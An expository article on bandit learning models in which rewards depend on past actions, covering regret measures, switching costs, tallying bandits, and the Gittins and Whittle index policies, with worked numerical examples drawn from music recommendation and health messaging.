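# Bandit models with rewards that depend on past actions

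## What is a bandit problem, and what changes when choices alter later rewards?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among several options whose payoffs it does not know, and after each choice it sees only the payoff of the option it took. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out at different rates. The mathematics goes back to a 1933 proposal for dividing patients between two treatments in a clinical trial, and websites now use it to pick advertisements, headlines and recommendations. The textbook version assumes that an option's average payoff stays the same however often the learner chooses it. Bandit models with rewards that depend on past actions drop that assumption. In these models, an option may become less or more rewarding with repeated use, recover with rest, or drive the user away.

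### The ordinary problem

Suppose a music service plays one listener a track at a time, each from one of five genres. Each genre is an *arm*, and playing a track from it is a *pull*. The *reward* is 1 if the listener listens to the whole track and 0 if the listener skips it. The *horizon*, $T$, is the number of rounds over which the service adds up its rewards.

Real services do something close to this. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Spotify's Home page that learns what mix of music, podcasts and audiobooks to show each user, based on signals such as the time of day and the device. The designer chooses the reward. In *Impatient Bandits* (2025), which also grew out of work at Spotify, the reward is the user's average engagement over the 60 days after a recommendation. Engagement is a measured response, such as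 clicks or listening time, and may not match how much the listener benefits.

The standard assumption, as Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, states it, is that every pull of arm $a$ draws its reward independently from a distribution that depends on $a$ and on nothing else. Write $\mu(a)$ for the mean of that distribution and $\mu^*$ for the highest mean among the $K$ arms. If the learner pulls arm $a_t$ in round $t$, its *regret* is

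$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

The comparator here is the policy that pulls the best single arm in every round. In the ordinary problem no policy does better, so a learner who knew all the means would follow it. Regret is *sublinear* when it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

The problem is hard because the learner has to earn rewards and gather information with the same pulls. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a learner has tried arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 only five times, with two successes. Pulling arm 1 again because it has the best record is *exploitation*. But five tries are little evidence, and arm 3 may well be better than arm 1. Pulling it to find out is *exploration*. A learner that only exploits can get stuck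 on a poor arm from the start. Suppose an arm with a true success rate of 0.7 succeeds on its first two pulls. Its estimate is now above the 0.5 that the learner assumes for untried arms, so the learner will probably keep pulling it forever, even if the other arms succeed at rates of 0.8 and 0.9.

An upper-confidence-bound rule deals with this by adding a bonus to each arm's average reward so far, with larger bonuses for arms pulled less often. It then pulls the arm with the highest score. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) traces the idea to a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins. In Slivkins's version, the bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln T / n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm. With a horizon of 10,000, the bonus in the example above is about 0.14 for arms 1 and 2 and 1.9 for arm 3. The scores are 0.74, 0.54 and 2.3, so the rule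 tries arm 3. With high probability, every arm's true mean lies within one bonus of its average. The best arm's score is then at least $\mu^*$, and the pulled arm's score is at least as high. So the pulled arm's true mean falls short of $\mu^*$ by at most twice its bonus. The bonus shrinks as $n$ grows, so an arm pulled many times cannot be much worse than the best. Adding up the shortfalls gives expected regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$.

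Thompson sampling, the 1933 proposal, explores through randomness instead of a bonus. For each arm, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the arm's unknown mean. With 0-or-1 rewards this can be a beta distribution, which has two parameters and covers the interval from 0 to 1. Both parameters start at 1, which makes every mean equally likely. A success adds 1 to the first and a failure adds 1 to the second. In every round the rule draws one random value from each arm's distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In the three-arm example it would pull arms 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities, given the record, that each arm is the best. The rule therefore explores arm 3 but almost never arm 2, which a thousand tries have all but ruled out. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives a bound of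 order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ on the expected regret of Thompson sampling.

Both rates are close to the best possible, because no rule can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{KT}$ on every problem. Slivkins's proof considers $K$ arms that succeed half the time, except for one that succeeds with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. Finding that arm takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls per arm, or $K/\varepsilon^2$ in all. When $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{K/T}$, the learner cannot identify that arm reliably within $T$ rounds, so in every round it has a fair chance of picking a wrong one and losing $\varepsilon/2$. Over $T$ rounds the loss is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is therefore the benchmark. At that rate, four times as many rounds double the total loss and halve the loss per round. A cruder rule, which explores every arm equally for a while and then commits to the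 apparent winner, has regret of order $T^{2/3}$. On any one problem, where the gaps between arms stay fixed as $T$ grows, an upper-confidence-bound rule does much better than the benchmark, with regret of order $\log T$. The benchmark is higher because it also covers gaps too small to detect in $T$ rounds.

### What a reward can depend on

All of this assumes that a pull changes only what the learner knows. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a song on repeat as an exception, since it pleases less with each listen and recovers once the listener has heard other things. The assumption also failed in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which tested it on people rating comics. Once a pull can change later rewards, a model has to specify what an arm's reward depends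 on, and most models in the literature use one of four quantities.

In the simplest models, an arm's reward depends on how many times it has been pulled. A novelty song, for example, is funnier on the first play than on the tenth, and a break doesn't make it funny again. In other models, the reward depends on the time since the last pull. A listener enjoys an old favourite again after three days without it, regardless of how often they played it before.

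A decaying sum of past pulls keeps more of the history. An artist whom the service played all week stays tiresome for longer than one it played once. In the model of rebounding bandits, each arm has a satiation level $s_t$, which, leaving out random noise, follows

$$s_t = \gamma\,(s_{t-1} + u_{t-1}), \qquad \text{reward} = b - \lambda s_t,$$

where $u_{t-1}$ is 1 if the learner pulled the arm in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly satiation fades, $b$ is the reward of a fresh arm, and $\lambda$ sets how much satiation hurts.

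Lastly, the reward may depend on a state that changes on its own as well as in response to past actions. For example, a news podcast becomes more out of date each day, and each episode the listener hears leaves less that is new. In *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025), an arm's expected reward depends on a state that starts at an unknown value and changes from round to round.

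The table applies one made-up rule of each kind to the same schedule. The learner pulls arm A in rounds 1 to 3, plays something else in rounds 4 and 5, and returns to A in round 6. Each entry is the reward A would give in that round.

| A's reward depends on | Rule | 1 (pull) | 2 (pull) | 3 (pull) | 4 (rest) | 5 (rest) | 6 (pull) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of past pulls | 1, less 0.2 per past pull | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
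| Time since last pull | 0.4 one round after a pull, 0.7 after two, otherwise 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Decaying sum of past pulls | $b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.8$, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| State that also moves by itself | 1, less 0.1 per round and 0.1 more per pull | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The learner sees only the columns in which it pulls. The top and bottom rows are identical for the first three pulls, so a learner that plays A three times in a row cannot tell wear from age. To find out, it has to stop playing A, wait, and play it again. The reward in round 6 is then either 0.4 or 0.2, depending on which is the cause.

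In the second row, A oddly gives a reward of 0.4 both after one play and after three in a row, because the time since the last pull is the same. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2021) fixes this by counting from the last *switch* into or out of an arm. The state is $-m$ after $m$ consecutive pulls and $+m$ after $m$ rounds of rest, so the reward can fall gradually during a run. The reward can also rise and fall with the length of the rest, which covers periodic tastes.

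Each of the four quantities describes a single arm. A pull can also change other arms, as when advertising one product increases sales of products that go with it. Genalti, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering*, model this with a graph whose edges show which arms change together.

### Rested and restless arms

A *rested* arm changes only when the learner pulls it, while a *restless* arm can also change when it is not pulled. *Online Learning of Rested and Restless Bandits* (2011) uses this distinction for arms that are Markov chains, which are systems that move at random between states, with the odds of each move depending only on the current state. The distinction does not matter when reward distributions are fixed, because the next draw comes from the same distribution however long the learner waits.

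*A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the two kinds of arm with content that loses its appeal. A listener gets bored of a genre because the service keeps recommending it (rested), or content becomes outdated whether or not anyone plays it (restless). In the table, only the first row is a rested arm. Some writers use "restless" only for arms whose rewards change over time regardless of what the learner does. Under that definition, an arm whose rewards fall with use and recover with rest is neither rested nor restless, and Laforgue and colleagues classify their arms this way. Under the broader definition, such an arm is restless.

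### Why the learner now has to plan

The *greedy policy* always pulls the arm with the highest current reward. It is the best policy when rewards change only with time, because the learner's choices don't affect later rewards. When they do, the greedy policy can do badly even if it knows every reward exactly, as an example from Laforgue and colleagues shows. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 if the learner did not pull it in the previous round and a small positive reward $\varepsilon$ if it did. Arm 2 always gives 0. The greedy policy pulls arm 1 every round, because $\varepsilon$ is more than 0, and collects $1 + (T-1)\varepsilon$ over $T$ rounds. Alternating between the arms collects $T/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 rounds, the greedy policy collects 1.99 and alternating collects 50.

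The best single arm does no better than the greedy policy here, so low regret against that arm would mean little. *Regret Bounds for Restless Markov Bandits* (2012) makes the same point about arms that change on their own, where a policy that switches at the right moments can earn much more than the best arm. Genalti and colleagues therefore measure *policy regret*, the shortfall against the best possible policy when rewards respond to that policy's own pulls.

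The right framework for such problems is the *Markov decision process*. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, define it by four things: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. The ordinary bandit is the special case with a single state, as *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) points out. Laforgue and colleagues' example needs two, "arm 1 fresh" and "arm 1 just played". Pulling arm 1 always leads to "just played", and pulling arm 2 leads back to "fresh". Arm 2 pays nothing, and the only reason to pull it is the state it leads to. The greedy policy never makes that investment. (If $\varepsilon$ is above one half, the investment is not worth making, and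 pulling arm 1 every time is right after all.)

The same construction works for every row of the table. The state is a list with one entry per arm, giving the quantity that determines that arm's reward, plus the round number if it matters. The current state and the arm pulled determine the next state or its probabilities, so the problem is a Markov decision process.

If each arm can be in any of $m$ states, the list for $N$ arms can take $m^N$ values. *Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms* (2022) identifies this exponential growth as the obstacle to solving the process directly. With ten states per arm, 5 arms have 100,000 joint states and 20 arms have $10^{20}$.

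Extra rounds also make the problem harder, though how much depends on the model. When only pull counts matter, 5 arms can be in about 4.6 million states after 100 rounds. The number of states grows much faster with a decaying sum. With $\gamma = 0.5$, every distinct history of pulls produces a distinct satiation level, so a single arm has 1,024 possible levels after 10 rounds and more than a billion after 30. Trying every sequence of pulls is also impractical, since there are $K^T$ of them, or about 95 trillion for 5 arms and 20 rounds.

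When rewards change only with time, and not with the learner's choices, the greedy policy is optimal however many states the arms have, so a large number of states doesn't by itself make a problem hard. The first question about any of these models is therefore what the best policy is when the learner knows exactly how every arm's reward changes. In the ordinary bandit, the best policy is to pull the arm with the highest mean. Laforgue and colleagues prove that computing the best policy for the last-switch model is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

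The other question is how much reward the learner loses by having to learn the dynamics. The learner is worse off than in the ordinary problem because pulling an arm, the only way to measure it, may change what the learner is trying to measure.

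## What should the learner be compared with?

A learner's regret depends on what it is compared with. The best single arm is the right comparator in the ordinary bandit, but when rewards depend on the learner's past pulls, the usual calculation can give zero regret to a learner that earns a fifth of what it could have earned.

### Where the usual yardstick fails

*Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (Heidari, Kearns and Roth, 2016) gives an example with two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of $i/T$ on its $i$-th pull, so it improves with use. Arm 2 always gives 0.1. Over $T = 100$ rounds, a learner that always pulls arm 2 gets a total reward of 10.

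*External regret* compares the learner's total reward with what the best single arm would have given in the same rounds, keeping the learner's actual past pulls fixed. The learner has never pulled arm 1, so arm 1 would have given its first-pull reward of 0.01 in every round, or 1 in total. The learner earned 10 from arm 2, so its external regret is zero. But if it had pulled arm 1 from the start, its rewards would have risen from 0.01 to 0.02 and so on up to 1, for a total of 50.5.

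A learner that always pulls arm 1 also has zero external regret, because over its rounds arm 1 gives a total reward of 50.5 and arm 2 would have given 10. Yet it earns about five times as much as the other learner, and the gap between their rewards, $0.4T + 0.5$, grows linearly with the horizon $T$.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, trace the problem to the definition. Let $r_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the reward in round $t$ after the pulls $x_1,\dots,x_t$, and let $X_1,\dots,X_T$ be the learner's pulls, which may be random. (They work with losses, which turns the signs around.) External regret is then

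$$\max_{y}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(r_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y) - r_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big)\right].$$

The comparator's arm $y$ appears only in the last position, after the learner's own history. This describes someone who secretly pulls $y$ while the rewards go on responding to the learner's pulls, which nobody can do. Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret* instead:

$$\max_{(y_1,\dots,y_T)\in\mathcal{C}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y_1,\dots,y_t) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right].$$

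Here the rewards depend on the comparator's own past actions. $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of competing action sequences, and in most of their results it contains only the sequences that repeat one arm. If rewards don't depend on past actions, the two definitions agree.

A learner can also keep its external regret low by making the other arms worse. Suppose that pulling a certain arm makes every arm give a reward of 0 in the next round. A learner that pulls this arm forever collects almost no reward, but its external regret never exceeds 1, because no other arm would have given any reward after the first round. A music service that left its listener bored with everything would similarly have low external regret.

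### Why some restriction is necessary

Policy regret is a better measure but much harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret, even against the best fixed arm, if rewards can depend on the whole past. Any learner chooses its first arm before seeing any rewards, so with $K$ arms there is some arm $y$ that it pulls first with probability $p \ge 1/K$. In the counterexample for that learner, every arm gives a reward of 1 in round 1. From round 2 on, every arm gives a reward of 0 if the first pull was $y$ and 1 otherwise.

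With probability $p$ the learner loses $T-1$, so its expected loss is $p(T-1)$. Any fixed arm other than $y$ earns the full reward of $T$. The policy regret is therefore at least $p(T-1)$, which grows linearly in $T$. The external regret is zero, because all the arms give the same reward in each round.

The proof needs only one uninformed pull with a permanent effect. Researchers therefore restrict how rewards can react to past pulls. The most common restriction is *bounded memory*, under which the reward depends only on the current pull and the $m$ pulls before it. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead lets rewards depend on the whole past, as long as the total size of the reaction is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$.

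### Playing in blocks

When memory is bounded, Arora and colleagues can convert an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with sublinear policy regret against the best fixed arm. They divide the horizon into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than the memory bound $m$. The algorithm picks an arm at the start of each block, and the learner pulls it until the block ends. The algorithm then receives the block's average reward as if it were the reward of a single round.

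This works because the influence of earlier pulls runs out. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, every pull that still matters was a pull of the current arm, so the reward is exactly what the arm would have paid had the learner pulled it from the start. The first $m$ rounds can be off by at most 1 each. If the original algorithm has external regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, even when rewards react, the policy regret of the block version is at most

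$$\tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The term $\tau R(T/\tau)$ is the algorithm's regret over $T/\tau$ blocks, multiplied by the block length $\tau$. The term $mT/\tau$ covers the distorted rounds at the start of each block, and the final $\tau$ covers any rounds left over at the end.

Arora and colleagues apply this to EXP3, a randomised algorithm for arms whose rewards vary arbitrarily over time. Its external regret is of order $\sqrt{J}$ for a fixed number of arms, which makes the learning term of order $\sqrt{\tau T}$. Longer blocks raise that term and reduce the regret from distorted rounds. The two balance at order $T^{2/3}$ when $\tau$ is about $T^{1/3}$. With a million rounds and $m = 1$, that means 10,000 blocks of 100 rounds and, leaving out constants, a regret of about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary benchmark of $\sqrt{T}$. The full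 bound is $(m+1)(7K\log K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ plus smaller terms. A similar bound holds against a comparator that changes arms a fixed number of times.

### The cost of switching arms

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) showed in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that the extra regret is unavoidable, which was an open question in 2012. In their problem, the learner loses 1 every time it changes arms. One motivation is that users find it annoying when a website changes its content too often. The rewards vary over time but depend on the learner's past actions only through the switching cost, so the memory is one pull. The comparator is the best fixed arm, which never incurs this cost. For any learner, there is a sequence of rewards that forces regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\log T$. If the learner could see every arm's reward in each round, regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ would be achievable despite the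 switching costs.

The proof hides the best arm behind noise that all the arms share. Every arm pays the same randomly drifting amount, except that one arm always pays slightly more, by $\varepsilon$. A learner that stays on one arm sees only the drift and can't tell whether it is on the better arm. Switching produces a small jump in the reward, but the random steps of the drift are much larger than $\varepsilon$, so the learner needs many switches to detect it. If $\varepsilon$ is about $T^{-1/3}$, it needs on the order of $T^{2/3}$ switches and pays for each. If it doesn't switch that often, it risks losing $\varepsilon$ in most rounds, which again adds up to order $T^{2/3}$. (Logarithmic factors aside, in both cases.)

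If the noise were independent in each round, the learner could average each arm over one long stretch and find the best with only $K-1$ switches. Noise that follows an ordinary random walk prevents this, and *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) used such a walk to prove a $T^{2/3}$ bound, but the walk wanders far outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues therefore build each round's value by adding a fresh random step to the value of an earlier round, whose number comes from changing the last 1 in the current round's binary number to a 0. For example, round 180 (10110100) builds on round 176 (10110000). Over a million rounds, no value is the sum of more than 20 steps, which keeps the walk in range. Each switch also affects at most 20 of the comparisons between a round and the one it builds on, so the learner gains little information from a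 single switch.

The bound implies that a learner such as EXP3, whose regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ when switching costs are not counted, must switch in nearly a constant fraction of rounds on some problems. Gan (2026) later showed in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* that the optimal regret is, up to constant factors, the smaller of $T$ and $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\log^{2/3}(2+T/K)$, so simple blocks are slightly suboptimal. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within a block and gives more weight to rewards observed close to a switch.

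Seeing every arm's reward no longer helps if the reaction is slightly more general. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, delay the payoff by one round, so the learner receives the payoff of its previous pull, less the switching cost. The rewards it sees then give no information about the arms it did not pull, and policy regret is again of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

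### A fixed arm or any sequence

The best fixed arm can be a poor standard, as in Laforgue and colleagues' example of an arm that needs rest. Malik, Li and Singh (2022) use a similar case in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, with two arms that each give a reward of 1 if not pulled in the previous round and 0 otherwise. Over $T$ rounds, always pulling the same arm earns 1 in total and has zero policy regret against the best fixed arm, while alternating earns $T$. Malik and colleagues call the shortfall from the best possible sequence of pulls *complete policy regret*, which is $T-1$ for the learner that always pulls the same arm.

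Under the definition above, this learner's external regret is $T-1$, not zero as they report, because the neglected arm would have given a reward of 1 in every round after the first. So either measure can be zero while the other grows linearly.

Many authors use "policy regret" for both versions. Arora and colleagues mostly compare the learner with the best fixed arm, as do Feng and Loh. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) uses the best fixed policy in a game, given the responses that this policy would have provoked from the opponent. Heidari and colleagues use the best policy of any kind. A policy regret rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the comparator is stated. In Heidari and colleagues' own example, the best fixed arm and the best policy both earn 50.5, because every arm improves with use. They prove that the best policy in that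 case pulls one arm throughout.

A learner can't, in general, compete with every sequence of actions, even when rewards don't depend on past actions. Suppose a fair coin toss decides in each round which of two arms gives reward 1 and which gives 0. Over $T$ rounds, the best sequence in hindsight has total reward $T$, but no learner can expect more than $T/2$. So competing with every sequence requires the rule that produces the rewards to stay the same over time.

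That isn't enough either. Malik and colleagues describe a problem like a combination lock, in which one arm gives a reward only after a secret sequence of $m-1$ pulls. Finding the sequence takes on the order of $2^m$ rounds, or about a million for $m = 20$.

Their *tallying bandit* rules out such locks because an arm's average reward depends only on how many times the learner pulled it in the last $m$ rounds, counting the current one. The average can rise or fall with the count in any way. With 5 arms and $m = 10$, the learner has 50 averages to estimate, although there are almost 10 million possible histories of 10 pulls.

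Their algorithm considers only schedules that repeat every $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, because one of these is always close to the best sequence. It plays a schedule several times and throws away the early repetitions, whose rewards may still reflect older pulls. Each later reward is a sample for one combination of arm and count, and helps evaluate every schedule that contains it. The algorithm then drops the schedules that look clearly worse than the best one and measures the rest more precisely.

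In a tallying bandit, complete policy regret can be kept to at most order $mK\sqrt{T}$, and no algorithm can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{mKT}$, ignoring logarithms. The upper bound grows more slowly in $T$ than the $T^{2/3}$ regret of the switching problem, even though the comparator is stronger. The averages in a tallying bandit stay fixed, while the rewards that Dekel and colleagues construct keep drifting.

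The algorithm has to know $m$, although Malik and colleagues sketch a version that needs only an upper limit on $m$, with a worse dependence on $m$ and $K$. It is also impractical to run as described, because with 5 arms and 10,000 rounds it would have to track about $10^{70}$ schedules. If $m$ is comparable to $T$, the lower bound is linear in $T$. Models in which arms wear out or improve permanently have $m = T$, and they avoid this linear lower bound by assuming that rewards change in one direction.

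In a tallying bandit, a pull in the previous round counts the same as one $m-1$ rounds ago. Malik, Igoe and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Tallying Bandits*, let recent pulls count for more, which is closer to how people remember. This small change brings back the exponential problem. With unequal weights almost every pattern of past pulls can give a different total, so an arm may have around $2^m$ different rewards to learn instead of $m$. (Rebounding bandits avoid this, because a formula with three unknown numbers per arm determines all the rewards.)

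A good rate is possible again if some arm, after enough consecutive pulls, gives a reward at least as high as any other choice could. Regret is then of order $\sqrt{KT} + (m+M)K$ up to logarithms, where $M$ is a known upper limit on the memory length $m$, so memory adds a fixed term instead of multiplying the main one. The assumption suits darts players, who throw better after a warm-up throw, but not a listener who tires of a song. It also means that the best sequence mostly repeats a single arm.

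Memory can also add little regret without that assumption if the learner already knows how past actions affect rewards. *Bellman-Centric Learning* (Liu and Jia, 2026) describes each action by a list of features and uses a known rule to combine the last $M$ actions with $d$ unknown numbers to give the reward. For rewards and noise of fixed size, regret against the best sequence of actions is of order $dM + d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Liu and Jia prove that this is close to the best possible. Their learner only has to estimate the $d$ numbers, whereas a learner in a tallying bandit also has to find out how past pulls change the rewards.

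### Shorter plans and fractions of the optimum

The best sequence of pulls over the whole horizon is often too hard to compute, so Leqi and colleagues use *lookahead regret*. They divide the horizon into blocks of $w$ rounds and compare the learner in each block with the best plan for those rounds. Each plan starts from the user state produced by the learner's earlier pulls, and it fixes its own pulls in advance, without responding to random noise. The regret is the sum of the learner's shortfalls over all blocks.

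With $w = 1$, the comparator is the best arm at that moment, so the greedy policy has no regret. With $w = T$, it is the best sequence of pulls over the whole horizon. The algorithms in *Recovering Bandits* (2019) plan in a similar way for arms that recover with rest. Every $d$ rounds, they use estimates of how each arm recovers to choose among the possible sequences of the next $d$ pulls.

Lookahead regret ignores rewards lost because of pulls in earlier blocks. In Arora and colleagues' impossibility proof, a learner that pulls $y$ first earns nothing from round 2 on. After that pull, no plan can earn anything from the second block on, so the learner's lookahead regret is at most $w-1$ for any horizon.

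A *competitive ratio* is the learner's total reward divided by the optimum, whereas regret is the difference between the two. A policy with a ratio of one half earns at least half the optimum on every problem in the class. Some papers use the inverse, which is 2 for this policy. Such guarantees are useful when no fast method can find the optimum or when sublinear regret cannot be achieved. In the long run they are weaker than sublinear regret guarantees, because a policy that always earns 90 percent of the optimum has linear regret whenever the optimum grows linearly.

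The table gives scores for two learners over 100 rounds. The first always pulls arm 2 in Heidari and colleagues' example and earns 10. The second always pulls the arm that needs rest in Laforgue and colleagues' example. That arm gives a reward of 1 after a rest and 0.01 otherwise, so the learner earns 1.99.

| Measure | Always the flat arm (earns 10) | Always the arm that needs rest (earns 1.99) |
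|---|---|---|
| External regret | 0 | 0 |
| Policy regret, best fixed arm | 40.5 | 0 |
| Complete policy regret | 40.5 | 48.02 |
| Lookahead regret, $w = 1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Lookahead regret, $w = 2$ | 0 | 48.02 |
| Lookahead regret, $w = 50$ | 15.5 | 48.02 |
| Fraction of the optimum | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The comparator has to look further ahead when rewards respond more slowly to past actions. Planning two rounds ahead is enough to show that an arm needs rest. But the improving arm doesn't overtake the flat one until its twentieth pull, so a learner that never tries the improving arm has zero lookahead regret for any $w$ below 20.

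### Whose rewards the comparators count

All of these measures add up the rewards the user reports at the time of each pull, after earlier pulls have had their effect. Suppose the improving arm is a game that a user rates 0.01 on the first day and 1 on the hundredth. A service with low policy regret offers the game nearly every day. The ratings and the regret are the same whether the user has come to appreciate a difficult game or has developed a compulsion to play it.

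If the user's first-day ratings applied throughout, a hundred days of the game would be worth 1 and a hundred days of the alternative would be worth 10. External regret uses those first-day ratings for a service that never offers the game. For a service that offers it daily, external regret uses the ratings the user gives after being changed by daily play. A service with low regret has therefore collected nearly as much reported reward as its comparator, but it may still have served the user badly.

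## When can the best policy be found by scoring each arm separately?

A learner that knows how every arm changes can use an index policy, which gives each state of each arm a number, computed without reference to the other arms, and always pulls the arm whose current number is highest. For 20 arms with ten states each, this requires computing 200 numbers instead of planning over $10^{20}$ joint states. If the arms are rested Markov chains and later rewards count for less, an index policy is optimal. For restless arms it usually isn't, but it can come close when there are many arms.

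### The Gittins index

Suppose a reward $t$ rounds from now counts for $\beta^t$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\beta$ is below 1. The *Gittins index* of an arm in state $x$ is the best ratio of discounted reward to discounted time that the learner can get by pulling the arm for a while and then stopping:

$$G(x) = \max_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t r(x_t)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t\right]}, \qquad x_0 = x.$$

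The stopping time $\tau$ may depend on what the arm has done so far.

Suppose $\beta = 0.9$ and an arm pays 0 on its first pull, 10 on its second and 0 ever after. The ratio of discounted reward to discounted time is 0 if the learner stops after one pull, $9/1.9$ (about 4.74) after two, and $9/2.71$ (about 3.32) after three. The index is the largest ratio, about 4.74. An arm that always pays 4 has index 4, so the learner should start with the first arm, even though its first pull pays 0. Pulling it twice and then switching to the constant arm earns $9 + 32.4 = 41.4$ in discounted reward, compared with 40 from the constant arm alone. If the constant arm paid 5, staying with it would be better (50 against 49.5).

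John Gittins and David Jones proved in the 1970s that always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal for rested arms. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) lists several later proofs, including one by Richard Weber that treats the index as a price. In this proof, an arm's Gittins index is the highest fee per pull at which the player can still break even on the arm by stopping at the right time. Each arm's fee starts at its index, drops whenever the index falls below it, and never rises. Under these fees, no policy can earn more in expectation than it pays.

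An arm's fees never rise, and because a rested arm changes only when pulled, they don't depend on what the player does with the other arms. Since early payments count for more, a player pays the most in total by always pulling the arm with the highest fee. The index policy does this, and it also breaks even, because it never leaves an arm whose index has climbed above its fee. So it earns the maximum. In the example, the fees are 4.74 twice and then 4 forever. Their discounted total is 41.4, which is also what the policy earns.

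The theorem also covers the ordinary bandit with unknown success rates. The learner's beliefs about an arm change only when it pulls that arm, so those beliefs can serve as the state of a rested arm. With $\beta = 0.9$, an untried arm whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 has an index of about 0.70. Its expected reward is 0.5, and the other 0.2 is the value of what the learner may find out by pulling it.

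Scoring each arm separately finds the best policy only under strict conditions. Over a finite horizon, the correct score depends on the number of rounds left as well as on the arm. In the example, the constant arm is the right choice when one round is left. Niño-Mora notes that index policies are also generally not optimal when switching arms incurs a penalty or when some arms are at times unavailable.

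### Whittle's subsidy

Peter Whittle's 1988 model lets arms change while they wait, and lets the planner pull $M$ of the $N$ arms in each round. Weber's argument no longer works, because an arm's fees now depend on how long the player has left it alone. Whittle's way round this was to loosen the constraint, so that the number of pulls only has to average $M$ per round. The planner can then enforce the average with a subsidy $\lambda$ for every arm it leaves alone. Once the subsidy is fixed, the arms stop competing with one another, and the planner can solve each one separately by maximising the long-run value of

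$$r(x, a) + \lambda(1-a),$$

where $a$ is 1 for a pull and 0 for rest. The *Whittle index* of state $x$ is the subsidy at which pulling and resting are equally good. The policy pulls the $M$ arms with the highest indices, and for rested arms with discounting the index is the Gittins index.

For example, suppose a health service can phone people who have stopped listening to its weekly recorded messages. A week in which someone listens is worth 1. Asha drifts in and out: without a call she listens next week with probability 0.5, whatever she did this week, and a call in a silent week raises this to 0.9. Bina never comes back on her own once she has stopped, but while she is listening she continues with probability 0.9. A call brings her back with probability 0.3. (Calls make no difference to someone who is already listening.)

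A planner who considered only next week would call Asha, because a call raises her probability of listening by 0.4, compared with 0.3 for Bina. With $\beta = 0.9$, having Bina listening instead of silent is worth $1/(1 - 0.81)$, about 5.3, because she tends to keep listening. For Asha it is worth only 1. The Whittle index of a silent week is the discounted gain in probability times this value, which is 0.36 for Asha and 1.42 for Bina.

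The index policy also does better than the greedy policy in Laforgue and colleagues' example of an arm that needs rest. With the same discount, that arm has an index of 1 when fresh and $-0.88$ just after a pull, while the arm that always gives a reward of 0 has an index of 0. The index policy therefore alternates between the two arms, which is optimal.

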